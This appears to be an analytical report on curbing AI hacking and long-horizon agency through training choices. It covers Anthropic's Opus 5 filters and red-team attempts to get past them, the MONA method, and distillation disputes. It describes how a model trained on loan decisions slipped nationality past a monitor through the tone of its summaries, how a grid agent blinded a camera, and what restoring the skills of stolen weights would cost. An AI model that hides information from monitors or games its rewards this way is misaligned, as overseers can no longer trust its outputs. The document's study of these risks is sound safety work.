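Leaving out the training may have held back Opus 5's specialised hacking skill. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic frames the gap as deliberate, though the company's announcement mentions the omission and the gap together without saying that one caused the other. The best evidence for this explanation is Opus 5's strength elsewhere. It beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a test of difficult software engineering, and came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, another programming test, at half the cost per task. If Opus 5 were just a smaller and weaker Mythos 5, it would probably trail in programming as well as in exploits.

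The other reading is that general training supplied most of the skill anyway. If Anthropic's account is right, neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 was deliberately trained on hacking tasks, so the whole rise from 2 complete exploits to 99 on ExploitBench came from other training. Sonnet 5, also trained without those tasks, produced none, so among these models the skill has risen steeply with general ability.

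Opus 5 also matched or passed Mythos Preview on some tests, about three and a half months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too risky to release to the public. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 flags with the extra prompting, while Mythos Preview had averaged 9.90, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview was still better at finishing exploits, scoring 70.8% on Firefox against 52.4% for Opus 5.

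Both readings can be true, since leaving out hacking tasks may lower hacking skill at any given date while general progress keeps raising it. The disagreement is about how large the first effect is, and the published scores can't settle it because Mythos 5 and Opus 5 differ in other ways.

The obvious difference is that Mythos is the larger class, though Anthropic doesn't publish either model's number of weights. Anthropic also finds that Opus 5 is behind Mythos 5 in long, autonomous biology research, and it doesn't claim to have left biology out of training. So part of the hacking gap could come from a general weakness of Opus 5 on the longest and hardest tasks, which would also fit the ExploitGym result at six hours.

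It is also unclear how much deliberate hacking practice Mythos 5 had. In April, Anthropic credited Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general strength in programming and reasoning. That skill rose abruptly. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 turned the Firefox vulnerabilities it had found into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. If general strength also explains Mythos 5's skill, leaving hacking tasks out of Opus 5's training did little to set it apart from Mythos 5, and the gap between them is mostly due to size.

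A cleaner comparison would train two copies of one pretrained model with reinforcement learning, one on hacking tasks and the other on the same number of ordinary programming tasks. The difference between their scores would be the effect of leaving out the hacking tasks. Repeating the experiment with models of two sizes would show whether the effect shrinks as models get stronger, which matters most for the future of the method. Anthropic could run this experiment but has published nothing like it.

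Moonshot's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closer, since it compared two versions of one model. The cut lowered the success rate by 9.5 percentage points. If the effect in Opus 5 were about that size, most of its 36-percentage-point deficit on the Firefox test would come from something other than the omission. But the tests differ, and Moonshot's cut removed text as well as tasks, so this is only a rough guide.

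### Looser filters on a weaker model

Besides leaving out the training, Anthropic gave Opus 5 filters modelled on Fable 5's. A probe that takes little compute reads the model's internal activity on all traffic, then a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. The filters still block exploit writing, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship commercial software.

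The filters on Opus 5 let every user look for flaws in source code, which Anthropic didn't allow on Fable 5.1 until more than a month later. Anthropic expected the Opus 5 filters to step in about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. It also doesn't require data retention for ordinary users of Opus 5, whereas it kept 30 days of traffic on Mythos-class models.

A developer can set looser deployment limits when the weights hold less of the skill. Conversely, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the company kept a wider safety margin on that model because it was better at hacking. Leaving out training on hacking tasks therefore means fewer interruptions for paying customers, a benefit unrelated to theft of the weights.

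For anyone using the model through Anthropic, the filters matter far more than the omission. The Opus 4.8 card gives scores with and without them:

| Opus 4.8 | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits | 8.8% | 0 |

No plausible effect of leaving out hacking tasks comes near the first row. But the second column exists only while Anthropic runs the model.

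The filters on Opus 5 also held up fairly well under attack. Anthropic tested them with an automated attacker, a model without safeguards that could query Opus 5 up to 400 times per task and learned each time whether the filters had blocked it. The attacker rarely succeeded. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the example tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Two other firms completed none. These were contracted tests on an earlier version of the model, and a determined group could spend much longer than 100 hours.

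The line between source code and compiled programs separates defenders from attackers imperfectly. Companies that keep their code private can have their own staff search it with Opus 5, while outsiders can't use the model to search the finished product. Mowshowitz notes that this favours those who share only compiled programs. Open-source software lacks this protection, because attackers can read its code as easily as its maintainers can. OSS-Fuzz, the test on which Opus 5 almost equals Mythos 5, consists entirely of open-source projects, so it measures roughly what the filters now let anyone do.

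### What defenders gain and lose

Most programmers benefit from this arrangement. They can ask a strong model to check their own code for security flaws without proving who they are, and the filters interrupt them less often when they patch known flaws or respond to an incident. Opus 5 also costs half as much as Fable 5.

Professional security testers in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program get a version of Opus 5 with fewer filters, but removing filters doesn't make the model better at hacking. On the Firefox test, that version would presumably still fail about half the time, while Mythos 5 fails about one time in nine. Testers who need the full skill have to get access to Mythos, which Anthropic has given to far fewer people.

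Exploits help defenders see which flaws are dangerous. A maintainer with 200 reported crashes wants to know which ones an attacker could use, and a working exploit shows that a crash is one of them. A model that is much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them will lengthen the list but do less to help sort it. This is awkward because defenders are already held up by checking and repairing flaws rather than by finding them.

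### What a thief would have

Someone who stole Opus 5's weights would not get the filters and could remove the model's refusals cheaply, so the scores above roughly describe what the thief would have. The model completes a simulated attack on a small company network in eight of ten attempts, and it finds flaws in open-source software about as often as Mythos 5 does on the only test of that skill.

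Opus 5's lack of training on hacking tasks would slow the thief at building exploits. If every attempt on the Firefox test had the same chance of success, a thief with Opus 5 would need about 1.9 attempts per working exploit (1 ÷ 0.524), and one with Mythos 5 about 1.1. That difference is small for someone working offline, where a failed attempt uses only computing time and alerts nobody. But some flaws are probably much harder to exploit than others, and Opus 5 might fail on those however often the thief tried. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 took full control of 4 targets and Mythos 5 took full control of 13, which suggests that the difference is larger when the model has to find its own flaw first.

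A thief could also train the model further. Nobody appears to have published a test of how much fine-tuning would bring Opus 5 up to Mythos 5's level. Anthropic could run one, but outsiders can't because they don't have the weights. Anthropic fine-tuned Opus 4.8 to bring out any hidden skill at stealthy behaviour, but for hacking it reported only tests of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with the safeguards off. Those tests measure the hacking ability that the safeguards block, not how much an attacker with money could add through further training.

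Evidence from other models is mixed on how much training on hacking tasks improves hacking ability. OpenAI's extra training on hacking puzzles barely improved gpt-oss. But most of gpt-oss's failures came from general faults, and Opus 5 has far fewer of those. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding flaws, and the model is much better than its predecessor at developing exploits. However, Z.ai is an experienced developer and hasn't shown how much of the gain came from that training.

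Practice material would be easy to find, since ExploitGym alone has hundreds of exploit tasks that a computer can score. Computing power and people who can train a very large model would be harder to get, so *R*, the cost of restoring the skill, is probably high for a criminal group and affordable for a state. This is a guess, and a fine-tuning test by Anthropic would be much better evidence than reasoning from other companies' models.

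### After Opus 5

Anthropic did not extend the restraint to its strongest models. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it described as its strongest released models in overall hacking skill. They were substantially ahead of Opus 5 on almost every hacking test in their system card. Moonshot made its own cut in October, while Z.ai had done the opposite in August.

This limits how much leaving out the training can protect against theft. Anthropic holds the weights of both lines, and a thief who could reach either would presumably take Mythos. Opus 5's weaker hacking skill would matter if its weights were easier to steal, or if Anthropic one day published the weights of an older Opus model. By then, open models might well hack better than Opus 5, in which case leaving out the training would no longer protect anyone.

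## Leaving out long-horizon reinforcement learning

Anthropic left hacking tasks out of Opus 5's training, but the model still became a much better hacker than its predecessor, probably because long programming jobs teach many of the same skills. A developer could also leave out the long jobs. The model would then practise only short tasks, or earn rewards for single steps that somebody judges sensible. Some people want this because they fear what a model might do to get a distant reward. It might also prevent someone who stole the weights from using them to run a long operation. MONA, the best-developed proposal, addresses the concern about distant rewards but does little about theft.

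### How MONA changes the reward

Researchers at Google DeepMind describe the method in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They want to prevent reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. They worry most about hacks that take several steps, because an early step can corrupt how people evaluate a later one.

Suppose an agent works through a task in steps and receives a reward *r* at each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that the action at step *i* increases

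$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i}\, r_T.$$

Here *T* is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. An action that earns nothing now is still worth taking if it leads to a large reward later. Training can therefore produce long plans nobody thought of, including plans to cheat.

MONA keeps only the first term of that sum and adds an approval score in place of the rest:

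$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

The immediate reward is *r<sup>I</sup>*. The approval, *r<sup>A</sup>*, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, another AI model or a prediction market, but must score the action without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still learn to take steps that help later, as long as the overseer can see why they would.

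In this example with invented numbers, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its second reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. The table sets γ to 1.

| What the agent writes first | Approval for the tests | Reward for the program | Total under ordinary training | What counts for the first step under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
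| Easy tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they make the second step easier. Under MONA the reward for the second step does not affect the first, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. A real experiment of this kind on Gemini 1.5 Flash used a weaker overseer that checked whether the tests were correct but not how much they covered. Ordinary training still produced simple tests and programs that failed better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

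### An experiment with loan applications

In another experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A second copy of the model monitored the rewriting and penalised any reference to nationality.

The researchers built the data so that a model would score higher by cheating, which meant basing decisions on the applicant's nationality. The correct decision matched nationality 100% of the time and cash flow 70% of the time, so a model that used only cash flow could get about 70% of the decisions right.

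Both training methods kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, so both models looked honest. But the model with ordinary training scored higher than an honest model could, because it had learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the finances of one applicant, a Welsh teacher, as sound. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it called the same finances a cause for concern. Swapping nationalities throughout the test data made this model's results much worse but had no effect on the model trained with MONA, which had scored about as well as an honest model can.

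The result held in five training runs, but the task had only two steps and the researchers had designed it to contain a hack. For longer tasks, they used a simple grid game with two boxes. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score with both, which is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra moves. The further ahead the training counted rewards, the more likely the agent was to block the camera. With an unreliable overseer, though, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed at the task and needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well.

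The approval also has to stay independent of results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the resulting score as the approval. The agent quickly learned to influence the copy's decision through the tone of the summary, and the hack came back. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, because an agent still has an incentive to make a bad step look good to its overseer.

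### What MONA leaves in the weights

MONA's designers want capable agents and think the method could produce ones far more capable than humans. The approval rewards long plans if the overseer can follow them. Even without approval, training on single steps doesn't ensure that a model acts one step at a time. The designers point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

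Someone who stole an agent trained with MONA would therefore get one that can plan about as far ahead as its overseers could follow. That is enough to do a great deal of harm, since an expert would understand all 32 steps in The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 completed. The thief could also continue training the agent with rewards for outcomes, and nothing in MONA would prevent this.

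A developer that wanted to keep the skill out of the weights would have to give up the approval as well.

| How the developer trains | What earns a reward | Long-horizon skill in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning on long tasks | The final result | Any plan that works, including ones nobody understands |
| MONA | Each step, as the overseer judges its future use | Plans that the overseer can follow |
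| Short tasks only | The result of each short task | Whatever pretraining and short tasks happen to teach |

Each of these restrictions makes the model less capable. *MONA* gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with a move that experts first took for a blunder and that no overseer would have approved in advance. The paper does not recommend MONA for today's systems, since current reward hacks do limited harm and developers can usually detect them. Training only on short tasks would reduce capability more, because the model would get no practice at the long jobs that customers pay agents to do.

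A developer can also choose a horizon between the extremes, counting real rewards for the next *M* steps and using an approval score in place of later ones. Rewards beyond *M* steps have no direct influence, whereas γ only reduces the weight of distant rewards. Developers could use *M* to limit a model's skill, setting it higher for models whose weights are better protected. Nobody appears to have tried this on a large model.

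### Turning a short-task model into an agent

Whether short-horizon training protects stolen or published weights depends on *R*, the cost of restoring the skill. The closest thing to a test is *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project by Moonshot and several universities. It trained a model on single-turn programming work and then measured how easily the model became an agent.

They started from an open Qwen model with 72 billion weights. They trained it further on about 150 billion tokens of material about fixing bugs, then trained it to imitate reasoning by DeepSeek's R1, and finished with reinforcement learning. In this last stage the model saw the relevant files, wrote a fix or a test in one turn, and received a reward of 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. Because these rewards were for outcomes, the project tests only the effect of limiting the horizon, not of avoiding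 outcome rewards.

They then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent on artificial bugs, exploring the code, running commands and revising its work over many turns. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, with one attempt at each and up to 100 turns. The model fixed 48.6% of the bugs without any reinforcement learning on long tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model a year earlier, had scored 49.0% in the same kind of scaffold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 62.3%.

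To see how much the earlier training had helped, Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original Qwen model on different numbers of the recordings. It needed all 5,016, about 400 million tokens, to reach its best score. The model with single-turn training matched that score after 100 recordings, or about 8 million tokens. Training on short tasks had cut the number of tokens needed to add the long-horizon skill by a factor of 48. After fine-tuning, the original model gained little beyond 50 turns, while the one with single-turn training was still solving more bugs after 70.

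The computing is cheap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one pass through all the recordings takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. On a rented chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, this would take about 120 hours and cost about $360. The same calculation gives about $14,000 for a model with as many weights as Kimi K3. K3 uses only some of its weights for each token, which would lower the cost, but spreading the work over many machines would raise it.

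Kimi-Dev is an imperfect stand-in for a model that has never done long tasks. Synthetic text with reasoning and agent-like interactions, repeated four times, made up about half of its extra training material. The original Qwen model is a better stand-in, and it needed many more recordings. Most importantly, 48.6% was far below the best agents even in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 74.9% in OpenAI's own scaffold.

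Eliciting longer reasoning on a single problem takes even less training. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 27% to 57%, partly because the researchers also made it continue reasoning when it would have stopped early. Most of that ability must already have been in the weights, as with the password-locked models.

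### Whether reinforcement learning adds skill or sharpens it

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at what it can already do, leaving it out would hide the skill without removing it. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeded. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often did better.

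A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If reinforcement learning raised the rate to 60%, the model would appear to have gained a new ability on an ordinary test, but by Yue and colleagues' measure the training would have added nothing.

Their finding suggests that leaving out reinforcement learning is a weak limit on short problems but a strong one on long problems, because long ones mostly require consistency. If a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *q*, and any mistake ruins the task, then the model succeeds with probability *q<sup>n</sup>*.

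| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would need tens of thousands of attempts, on average, to complete one 100-step task. Training that only raises its per-step reliability to 99.9% would let it succeed in about nine of ten attempts. These numbers exaggerate the difference because real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but they learn to do that through practice.

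Further reinforcement learning made Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro much better than K3 at exploiting software flaws, which shows how much this kind of training can add. K3 already had agent training, so even someone with the weights of a good agent would still have needed a large training run to reach K3.1 Pro's level.

Long-horizon reinforcement learning is also hard to do well, for several reasons that Yang and colleagues give. The reward often comes only at the very end, so it is hard to tell which of the many steps earned it. Training often becomes unstable or collapses once tasks run beyond a few dozen steps. Models that start without suitable skills misuse their tools or get stuck in loops. Developers also have to build thousands of practice environments. The AppWorld model described in the first section is a counterexample, since 90 tasks were enough to make a small model very good at using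 everyday apps. However, those tasks covered one well-defined domain, and a model that can handle only AppWorld would be of little use to someone who stole it.

### Scaffolds that supply the horizon

An attacker might also leave the weights alone and let software do the planning. Kimi-Dev shows how well this can work. Before turning it into an agent, Yang and colleagues ran it in a fixed sequence. The model found the faulty file and wrote 40 possible fixes and 40 tests, and the software picked the fix that did best on the tests. Each piece of work took a single turn. The model fixed 60.4% of the bugs this way, more than it later did as an agent with one attempt, and 48.0% when it wrote only one fix and one test.

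The software made up for the model's inconsistency. If a step succeeds 90% of the time and a reliable check detects each failure, a second try raises the rate to 99%, which would otherwise take more training. Programmers can detect failures by running tests, but an intruder in a live network often has no reliable way to do so.

The fixed sequence is less efficient than a real agent. The agent solved 74.0% of the bugs in at least one of ten attempts, and the fixed sequence needed 30 attempts to match that. The fixed sequence also works only because fixing a bug has the same few stages every time. A fixed sequence would be much harder to write for an operation in which each stage depends on what the last one uncovered.

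Attackers can download scaffolds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in late 2025 a suspected state group had AI agents carry out most of an attack, and that public frameworks such as PentAGI now reproduce much of the necessary software. Anthropic has since seen government hackers, criminals and lone individuals work this way, with people choosing the targets and reviewing the stolen data. These attackers used Claude models that already had extensive agent training. Their success shows that scaffolds are easy to get, but not whether a scaffold could make an agent out of a model without such training. The ARC-AGI-3 result doesn't settle this either, because the better setup raised the score of a model that OpenAI had already trained for long work.

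### Copying the skill from a product

The recordings that turned Kimi-Dev into an agent came from Claude, so the experiment was also a case of distillation. A company can keep its weights secure and still give away much of their agentic skill, because whenever an agent does a long job, the customer can save the steps it takes, the tools it uses and how it recovers from errors as training data.

Filters on dangerous subjects can keep exploits out of the copied data, but a model can still learn to plan and persist from recordings of ordinary programming. Anthropic therefore has separate classifiers for distillation, which must pick out suspicious patterns among millions of similar requests.

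Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for use in reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use |
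| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

At 100 exchanges each, the 5,016 recordings in the Kimi-Dev experiment would total about 500,000 exchanges, a seventh of the number Anthropic attributes to Moonshot. The alleged campaigns were therefore large enough to matter. Later in the year, according to ThePrint, Anthropic attributed a further 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' conversations through Claude and training on the replies.

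A strong AI product can lower the cost of long-horizon reinforcement learning as well as supply examples to imitate, because practice tasks and graders are among the things that make this training expensive. Anthropic describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, and says that companies also use strong models to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks.

### The advisory of September 2026

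On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development.

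The agencies' allegations all involve agentic skills. They say that DeepSeek copied agentic functions, among other things, that Moonshot copied software engineering and reinforcement learning, and that StepFun copied coding and agentic functions. They also accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to the agencies, the companies accessed the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hide who is sending the requests.

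The agencies recommend that American developers look for suspicious accounts and usage, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers has the same drawback as the hidden limit that Fable 5 had at launch, because a legitimate customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse work without knowing why.

The public evidence for these accusations is thin. The advisory gives totals and lists of models but not the underlying records. It also places DeepSeek's copying for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet the models it lists include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Later versions of V3 might explain this. Anthropic has given more detail, including its reasons for linking accounts to particular companies, but it competes with those companies and supports export controls against China. Anthropic's September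 report confirms one case of illicit distillation from its strongest class of models.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had made a similar argument after the first accusations about Kimi K3 (China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In July, researchers also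 objected that nobody had produced evidence that Moonshot distilled K3, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

The two sides disagree about who did what and whether it was legitimate, but neither disputes that distillation works. Moonshot's own researchers published an example in *Kimi-Dev*, using recordings that other researchers had already made public. That was open academic work, unlike the fraud the agencies allege, but it shows that published recordings of a strong agent help anyone training a model.

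Distillation alone tends to leave the student behind the teacher, as it did with Kimi-Dev. But a company can copy a good agent to get past the difficult early stage, then continue with its own reinforcement learning, which isn't limited by the teacher's ability. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, therefore overstated the case in September when he concluded that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" because they copy.

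If a leading developer left long-horizon training out of its models, other companies could not distil the skill from them, because there would be no recordings of those models doing long jobs. The limit would therefore affect other companies' models as well as the developer's own, whereas a deployment limit on dangerous subjects does not stop agentic skill from being copied. But a copying company can switch to another developer's models. Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, and the advisory's list covers the products of several American developers. All of them would have to leave the training out before the copying companies had to develop the skill themselves.

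### How strong the limit is at each level

Whether someone with the weights can add long-horizon skill afterwards depends on how much agency they want the model to have, and the evidence on this comes from quite different tasks.

| Level of skill | What it took to add | Protection from leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning about one problem | 1,000 examples and 26 minutes on 16 chips | Almost none |
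| Agent work in a familiar domain, such as fixing a bug or using apps | Between 100 and 5,000 recordings, or 90 practice tasks | Weak |
| The best current agents, on day-long projects or many-stage attacks | Large-scale reinforcement learning, as far as anyone has published | Probably strong against individuals, much weaker against large companies and states |
| Agents better than any that exist | Unknown, with no teacher to copy | Probably the strongest |

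The entries for the first two levels rest on experiments, and those for the last two are mostly inference. A direct test would take a strong, recent pretrained model that has had only short-task training, give a team a realistic attacker's budget to train it further, and measure how far the model then gets on day-long tasks. This would resemble the fine-tuning attacks on the Deep Ignorance models, except that the team would be trying to add persistence. Without such a test, the main evidence that frontier agency is expensive is how much the leading companies spend on it. They might be spending it on the last few percentage points of performance, which an attacker could do without.

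This limit also weakens over time. Anyone can now download open agents far better than Kimi-Dev was, so an attacker who wants an ordinary agent has no reason to turn a short-task model into one. In the first section's notation, *A* is already low at the first two levels. Leaving out long-horizon training would matter mainly for skills that only the newest closed models have, and only until an open model or a published set of recordings made those skills available.

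The limit could be more useful to a developer that wants to publish weights anyway. The developer could train its own product on long tasks and release an earlier version that has had only pretraining and short tasks. Researchers could still study the released model, and companies could adapt it to their own work. The Kimi-Dev result suggests that somebody would turn it into a passable programming agent within days. Making it as good as the developer's own product would take much longer, unless it was trained on that product's outputs.
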